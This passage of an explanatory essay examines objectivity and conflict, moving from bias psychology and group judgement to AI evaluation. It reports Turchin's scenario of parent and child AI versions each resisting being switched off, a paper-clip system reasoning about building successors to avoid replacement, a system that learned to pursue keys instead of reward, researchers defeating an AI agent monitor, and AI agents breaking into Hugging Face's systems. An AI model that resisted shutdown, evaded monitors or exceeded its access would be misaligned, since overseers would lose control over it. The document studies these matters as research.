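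Better information can still prevent some fights. Suppose the night is worth 10 points to whoever gets it, and appealing to a committee costs each astronomer 2 points. If Ada and Ben each think they have an 80% chance of winning, they each expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 points from an appeal, compared with 5 from a coin toss. Both will choose the appeal, although they can't both be right about their chances. If they agreed that each had a 50% chance, each would expect only 3 points from an appeal and would prefer the coin toss.

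Ada and Ben can avoid the appeal even if one of them is more likely to win. If they agree that Ada has an 80% chance, she expects 6 points from the appeal and Ben expects 0. A random draw that gave Ada an 80% chance would be worth 8 points to her and 2 to him. They don't have to be right about the chances, as long as they agree. If both thought the committee was evenly divided when it really favoured Ada, they would still toss a coin. They would also have to trust each other to accept the result.

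### Conflict within one agent

A person can also be torn between her own aims. Suppose a woman is choosing between jobs at a bank, a laboratory and a school, and cares about pay, interesting work and free time.

| Aim | Best job | Second | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Bank | Laboratory | School |
| Interest | Laboratory | School | Bank |
| Free time | School | Bank | Laboratory |

She decides to compare the jobs two at a time and prefer the one that does better on most of her aims. The bank beats the laboratory on pay and free time, the laboratory beats the school on pay and interest, and the school beats the bank on interest and free time. Whichever job she picks, another beats it. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for groups of voters in the eighteenth century.

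She hasn't made a mistake about any of the jobs, so learning more about them won't help if the rankings stay the same. She needs a different rule for trading off her aims. She could give each aim a weight and add up the scores, or she could take the job with the best pay. The second rule ignores two of the three things she cares about, and few people would call it objective, but it always gives a consistent ranking.

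A rule ends the conflict only if it controls what the agent wants or does. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has decided he would be better off without the drug, but he still craves it. Proof that his decision was objectively correct wouldn't remove the craving. A simple program that always takes the option with the highest score has no such conflict, whether or not the scores make sense. An AI system with many competing drives might be more like the addict.

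Removing an internal conflict isn't always an improvement. In Agolli's example, the agent whose self-assessment could veto its conclusions was more consistent but made worse decisions.

### A program and its successor

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, points out that an AI system that changes itself may crash if it edits the lines of code it is running. It can edit a copy instead, but it may then have to run the old and new versions, which he calls the parent and the child, at the same time. The parent has to test the child's abilities, look for faults and check that it has the right goals, and then one of them has to be switched off.

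Turchin describes two ways this could go wrong. The child might resist when the parent tries to switch it off, "perhaps rightly", because it knows that it is better. Or the parent might refuse to switch itself off. In either case, both versions could have accurate beliefs. If the parent gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and the child gives it 0.3, they can agree about every test result and still each want the other to be switched off.

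Some of their disputes would be about facts, and better measurement could settle these. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, and gives 5,050 wins to 4,950 as an example result. But if the two versions were equally good and no game ended in a draw, the new one would still win at least 5,050 games about 16% of the time, so the parent could reasonably attribute the result to luck.

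Turchin's remedies don't require either version to be objective. The parent could build a child that doesn't want to resist, or keep control of its copies through a system that it doesn't copy. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent doesn't need to be objective either, because it avoids the conflict by choosing only successors that suit its present values.

Salib thinks that the danger of conflict would make many AI systems decline to improve themselves. He imagines a system that makes paper clips and is considering whether to build a more capable system. It could give the new system an exact copy of its goal, but if the goal is to maximise the number of clips that "I" make, the two systems will compete for the same steel. Identical copies can conflict for the same reason. The copies that plan routes for the van avoid this because their goal is for the parcels to arrive, whichever copy plans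 the route.

The paper clip system could instead train its successor with a single score that counts clips made by either of them. But a system may learn to pursue something that only correlated with a high score during training. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key led to more reward. In a setting with twice as many keys as chests, the system went on collecting keys it had no use for. In the same way, the paper clip system might have learned to value bending metal, and its successor might learn to value casting it. The result could then be disastrous by the first system's standards, even if the successor made more paper clips.

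In a May 2024 paper, Salib predicts that AI progress will level off at about human ability if AI systems get what they want. He argues that it is easier to see the danger of a more capable system than to build one, and easier to build one than to give it the right goals. Systems at that level would therefore see the danger before they could remove it. They might also be better than humans at agreeing to hold back, because they could show one another their code.

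Critics have replied that a system with a simple goal could more easily check that its successor had the same goal. If so, the risk that a successor would have different goals would hold back a system with complicated, humane values more than one that only wanted paper clips. It isn't clear how much simplicity helps, though, because the hard part may be getting a trained system to reliably adopt any chosen goal.

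Another reply is that many upgrades hardly affect a system's goals. A system could use faster processors, add memory, or make temporary copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk form of self-improvement. He adds that humans would have a good chance of noticing if an AI system built a chip factory. He also says that a large enough increase in speed might still change the system's priorities.

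Salib's argument also depends on how much risk a system will accept. Suppose the paper clip system values only its own kind of clip and makes 100 a day. A successor would make 1,000 a day if it had the same goal and none if it didn't. A system that maximises its expected output will build the successor if the chance that it has the same goal is above 10%. If the system thinks there is a 50% chance that humans are about to replace it, it expects only 50 clips a day from doing nothing, so it will build the successor if that chance is above 5%. Only a much more cautious system would wait until it was nearly certain that the successor had the same goal.

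In these examples, the systems come into conflict because they want different things, which could happen even if none of them were mistaken about the facts. To avoid conflict, they need compatible goals. Salib mentions the possibility that there are moral facts every sufficiently intelligent system would grasp and adopt. This would support the claim about objectivity, because very capable systems would then end up with the same values, as *The Superwisdom Thesis* predicts.

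### When each side thinks the other is biased

The best evidence for a connection between objectivity and conflict comes from studies of people. *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), by Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin, reports a series of studies in which people saw those who disagreed with them as biased. This perception helped to explain, statistically, why people took a more aggressive approach to those they disagreed with.

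A statistical link of this kind could have another cause, such as strong feelings about the issue that make people both suspicious and aggressive. So Kennedy and Pronin also ran experiments in which they prompted some participants to see their opponents as biased. These participants responded with more hostility. People who responded this way seemed more biased themselves and less deserving of cooperation. The researchers call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral", because each side's reaction gives the other more reason to think it biased. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Psychology*, Pronin says the spiral can make it hard for people even to sit down and talk.

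Warning people about a bias may not be enough to stop it. *I AM Being Fair* describes three studies of how people judge their own conflicts and those between others. In the first, participants assumed that their own view of a conflict was fair and that anyone who disagreed was biased. In the second, the researchers led participants to favour a person they liked, but the participants denied that liking had influenced them. In the third, the researchers explained this bias and asked participants to correct for it, but the participants failed to do so, even though it was obvious what the researchers wanted.

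These findings support part of the claim. If people were better at seeing their own bias, they would have less reason to treat every disagreement as a sign of bias in someone else, and some conflicts might not escalate. But they wouldn't have to be perfectly objective. Two people who admit they may be biased can agree to let a third person decide, even if neither can tell how biased they are.

Accurate judgement could also make a conflict worse. In Kennedy and Pronin's experiments, people became more hostile when they were led to believe that their opponents were biased. A perfectly objective person would believe the same of an opponent who really was biased. Whether she also became hostile would depend on her temper and aims as well as her accuracy.

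We can therefore still make a weaker claim, that agents are prone to human-type conflict when their standards differ and each treats its own as neutral. This applies to the person who makes a resolution in January and resents it in March, if both times she thinks she is finally seeing clearly. It could also apply to the two versions of the report-writing program.

Suppose the old and new versions could agree to write half of the reports each. By its own weights, each would rate the work at 6.5 on average, halfway between 7.5 for its own policy and 5.5 for the other's. If the old version treats 0.7 as just the weight it happens to give honesty, this is a reasonable compromise, and better than a damaging fight that it has an even chance of losing. But if it believes that any unbiased judge would use 0.7, it will regard the new version's reports as objectively bad, and the new version's failure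 to see this as evidence of faulty judgement. Compromising would then mean knowingly accepting bad work half the time. The new version can reason in the same way about 0.3. Both could accept the compromise without finding a neutral weight if each recognised its own weight as one standard among others and preferred half of the reports to a fight.

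## Can outside checks supply the objectivity that self-judgement lacks?

Two people who suspect themselves of bias can ask a third person to settle their dispute. She will have her own biases, but she may notice something they missed, and they can object if she makes a mistake. Some philosophers think that knowledge becomes objective through this kind of criticism, so no one person has to be objective alone.

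### Criticism from other people

Helen Longino developed this view in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She argues that evidence supports a theory only together with background assumptions, which a scientist may not notice if all her colleagues share them. One of her examples is the chipped stones left by early humans, which couldn't by themselves show what they were used for. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting tools, while others, who thought women's gathering mattered more, took them for tools for preparing plants.

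Longino thinks a community is more objective the better it meets four conditions:

1. It has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. It changes its beliefs in response to criticism and doesn't merely tolerate it.
3. It has public standards that critics and defenders can both appeal to.
4. It treats qualified people as intellectual equals, so that nobody wins an argument through power or status.

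An appeals office where Ines could complain that the answer key is wrong on question 12 would meet the first condition, but it would fail the second if it never changed a mark.

Sandra Harding thinks objectivity also depends on where an inquiry starts. Her "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine their own social position as critically as they examine their evidence, and to start from the lives of people whom earlier research neglected. For example, an economist who counts only paid jobs as work may not notice that housework is left out, but someone who does it probably will. Harding considers the usual demand for value-neutral research too weak, because it doesn't expose values that everyone in a field shares. Putignano (2021), in *Feminist Epistemologies*, points out that both Harding and Longino accept a legitimate role for such values in science.

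Douglas observes that people who call a result objective are also telling others to trust it. Different processes give different reasons for trust. In her terms, objectivity is "concordant" when several people agree about what they observe and "convergent" when different methods lead to the same result. Ten astronomers looking through one faulty telescope may all report the same non-existent moon, but a telescope of another design could show that they were wrong.

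### When everyone shares the bias

A whole community can agree and still be wrong, like the ten astronomers. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context. She concludes that Longino gives a good reason for wanting diverse scientists, but a political one. A society of astrologers could publish criticism, respond to it, share standards and treat its members as equals, and still be wrong about how Saturn affects people's lives.

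One reply is that the astrologers don't really meet the conditions if they listen only to one another. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains that communities with diverse background assumptions are better able to recognise and change those assumptions. A critic can also attack the standards, for instance by asking whether the astrologers ever count their failed predictions.

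These replies show how a community can discover a shared bias, but they don't guarantee that it will. Perhaps no one alive has thought to question the assumption.

### Finding fault with other people's arguments

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to persuade others and for evaluating the arguments others make. On this theory, people look for arguments for their own side and don't examine them very hard, because others will point out the flaws. They are more careful with other people's arguments because they don't want to be misled. They therefore need critics more than they would if they judged all arguments equally well.

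Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested part of this theory in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using a trick borrowed from the choice blindness experiments. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. Later they saw their own answers and arguments beside those of another person, and could change their answers. For one problem the researchers had swapped the two, so participants evaluated their own argument believing it was someone else's.

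Among the participants who didn't notice the swap, more than half rejected their own argument (56% in one experiment and 58% in another). They were more likely to reject it if their answer was wrong, so they had become more discerning as well as harsher. They also rejected some good arguments, however. The swap also made them think they had originally given a different answer, so some of their harshness may have come from disagreeing with the argument rather than from thinking a stranger wrote it.

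Discussion lets people apply this stricter standard to each other. In a 1998 experiment, David Moshman and Molly Geil showed students four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and asked which cards they must turn over to test a rule. Suppose the rule is that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back, and the cards show E, K, 4 and 7. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only 9% of students working alone solved the problem, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

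Neither experiment shows why reasoning evolved, so a critic can accept the results without accepting the theory. The card puzzle is also unusually favourable to groups, because most people can recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. A group may do much worse when its members can't recognise the right answer or all start with the same prejudice.

### Hiding what a biased judge would use

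A judge who can't see her own bias may still keep it from affecting the result. Suppose a physicist expects to measure 50, but her data give 47. She may look for faults in her equipment and stop once a correction brings the figure to 50. In a blind analysis, a computer first adds a secret random number to the result, say 8.3, so that she sees 55.3. She has to settle every correction without knowing whether it brings the real result closer to 50. The computer then subtracts the 8.3, and she accepts the result, whatever it is.

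Preregistration also works this way. Researchers publish their question and method of analysis before they see the data, so they can't measure ten outcomes and then claim they always meant to study the most flattering one. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their plans. Other changes may have contributed to the drop. For example, ordinary care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add.

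The woman who wonders whether a year of reading made her wiser could use both methods. She could choose the marking criteria before the year began, then have a stranger mark her essays from before and after it, shuffled and with the dates removed. Her embarrassment at her old opinions and her pride in her new ones would not affect the marks. But she or somebody else would still have to choose the criteria, and choosing them in advance would not make them good.

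### Why independence matters

Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and they go with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

So the group is right 89.6% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the group is right only 80% of the time.

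Real judges usually fall between these extremes. Suppose that one question in ten misleads every judge, that their errors on the other nine are independent, and that each judge is still right 80% of the time overall.

| How the judges err | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| All misled by one question in ten, otherwise independently | 80% | 86.9% | 90.0% |
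| Always together | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, the group can't exceed 90% accuracy, however many judges it has. A better remedy would be to find a judge who isn't misled by the tenth question, even if she is less accurate overall, and to work out when to listen to her.

A majority can also be less accurate than its members. If three independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. In 1785, Condorcet worked out how a majority's accuracy depends on whether its members do better than chance.

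### Testing AI systems

Developers of AI systems use some of the same methods. A held-out test is a set of questions that developers keep out of a system's training and don't use to choose between versions. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a program, all of which would get 70% of questions right in the long run. If she tries each version on a different random set of 100 questions, the luckiest will probably score about 81%. On a held-out test, its expected score is still 70%. But if she then picks another version because it did well on the held-out test, she has used that test for selection and needs a new one.

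Developers can also use several AI judges from different companies. This reduces the effect of each judge's bias toward its own work, but the benefit is limited because different models make many of the same errors.

Varied judges can also help by noticing different things. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a judge by what it can tell apart. A judge that can't distinguish two reports has to give them the same verdict. A group can distinguish any two reports that at least one member can, so it may draw more distinctions than its best member. Adding a judge lets the group detect more only if the new judge can tell apart two things that no existing member can.

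Suppose one judge notices only wrong sums and another notices only invented references. Together they can detect both faults. A third judge that also notices only wrong sums may catch some that the first misses, but it can't detect any new kind of fault. The judges also have to pool their findings, because if they vote on whether a report is sound, the first and third will outvote the second whenever the only fault is an invented reference.

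### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most of what the public knows about the most capable AI systems comes from the companies that build them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators as a first step towards slowing the industry down. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published seven principles for such work, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators make them public.

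Anthropic acted first. In October six employees of METR, which ran the trials with programmers, got office space at the company and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Faculty, have more limited arrangements. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

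OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, data and records that bear on four agreed claims |
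| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Assessors speak to approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
| Publishing | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public | OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

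Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Critics say OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, and thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the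 relationships over time.

A limited check can still find faults. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR had earlier found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in the same way.

### An outside check on the pace of AI research

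METR's review of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research is a good test of what outsiders can add. It began before the September pledges and is separate from them. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. One problem was a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

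For the new review, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two of the review's figures. Scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

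These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the employees were wrong. If AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.85 times as fast. But anyone who treated the employees' figure as the speedup of the whole company would overestimate that speedup several times over.

The review also examined how Anthropic described itself. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement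 may have been literally true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

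Other people can't easily check METR in turn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave Longino's first and third conditions only partly met, because outside critics can't examine all the evidence behind the conclusion.

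METR is also only partly independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies provide the access and computing credit it needs. Its terms have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR, was written under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments. But readers can't tell from a published review how many unfavourable ones a company would have vetoed.

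### Who checks the evaluators?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated and had six days on site in all. They had so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones isn't a disinterested critic either, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

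The researchers therefore had to check the AI agents that were helping them check other AI agents. Mahran argues that this problem has no natural end, because every evaluator misses some distinctions, and certifying that limit would take a sharper evaluator with limits of its own. An evaluator also gets no warning when it is too crude for the task, because it passes the work just as an adequate one would. Alston's circular arguments for trusting perception leave people in a similar position, because they can be right to trust their senses without being able to prove it completely.

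Two evaluators with different weaknesses can each catch some of the other's mistakes, even if neither is better overall. People can also test an evaluator by planting known errors in the material it reviews. If it finds 15 of 20 planted errors, it probably misses about a quarter of errors like those. This estimate is useful, but it doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, so the regress of evaluators needing evaluators remains.

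### Measuring performance and choosing values

Enough independent testers can learn a good deal about how well an agent performs and whether a particular change helped. No tester has to be unbiased, as long as others can catch that tester's mistakes.

The same testers could confirm that the old version of the report-writing program scores 9 for honesty and 4 for output, and that the new version scores 4 for honesty and 9 for output. They would still need weights to combine these scores. A panel that voted to give honesty a weight of 0.6 would rate the old version 7 and the new one 6. Another panel might vote for 0.4 and get the opposite result. Both verdicts would be procedurally objective in Douglas's narrow sense, because anyone who used a panel's weight would get the same ratings as that panel.

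Adding more judges doesn't solve this. The calculation that turned 80% into 89.6% assumes that each question has a right answer and that the judges usually find it. If there are no facts about how much honesty matters, it makes no sense to say a judge is right about it 80% of the time. If there are such facts, nobody has an answer key to check whether the judges do better than chance. For example, the citizens of a slave-owning society might have voted by a large majority to approve of slavery.

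Outside criticism can still improve people's values. The voters in that society probably didn't ask the slaves, who could have corrected false beliefs about their lives and exposed the self-interest in their owners' arguments. Longino's fourth condition and Harding's strong objectivity both call for listening to such people. This kind of criticism removes factual mistakes and some partiality, and many moral disagreements may depend only on those.

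Some disagreements will remain. METR and Anthropic agree that the risk from the July models was low, which is mainly a claim about how likely a catastrophe was. Whether it was low enough depends on how much risk the benefits justify, and the people who share the risk may judge that differently from the company that earns the revenue.
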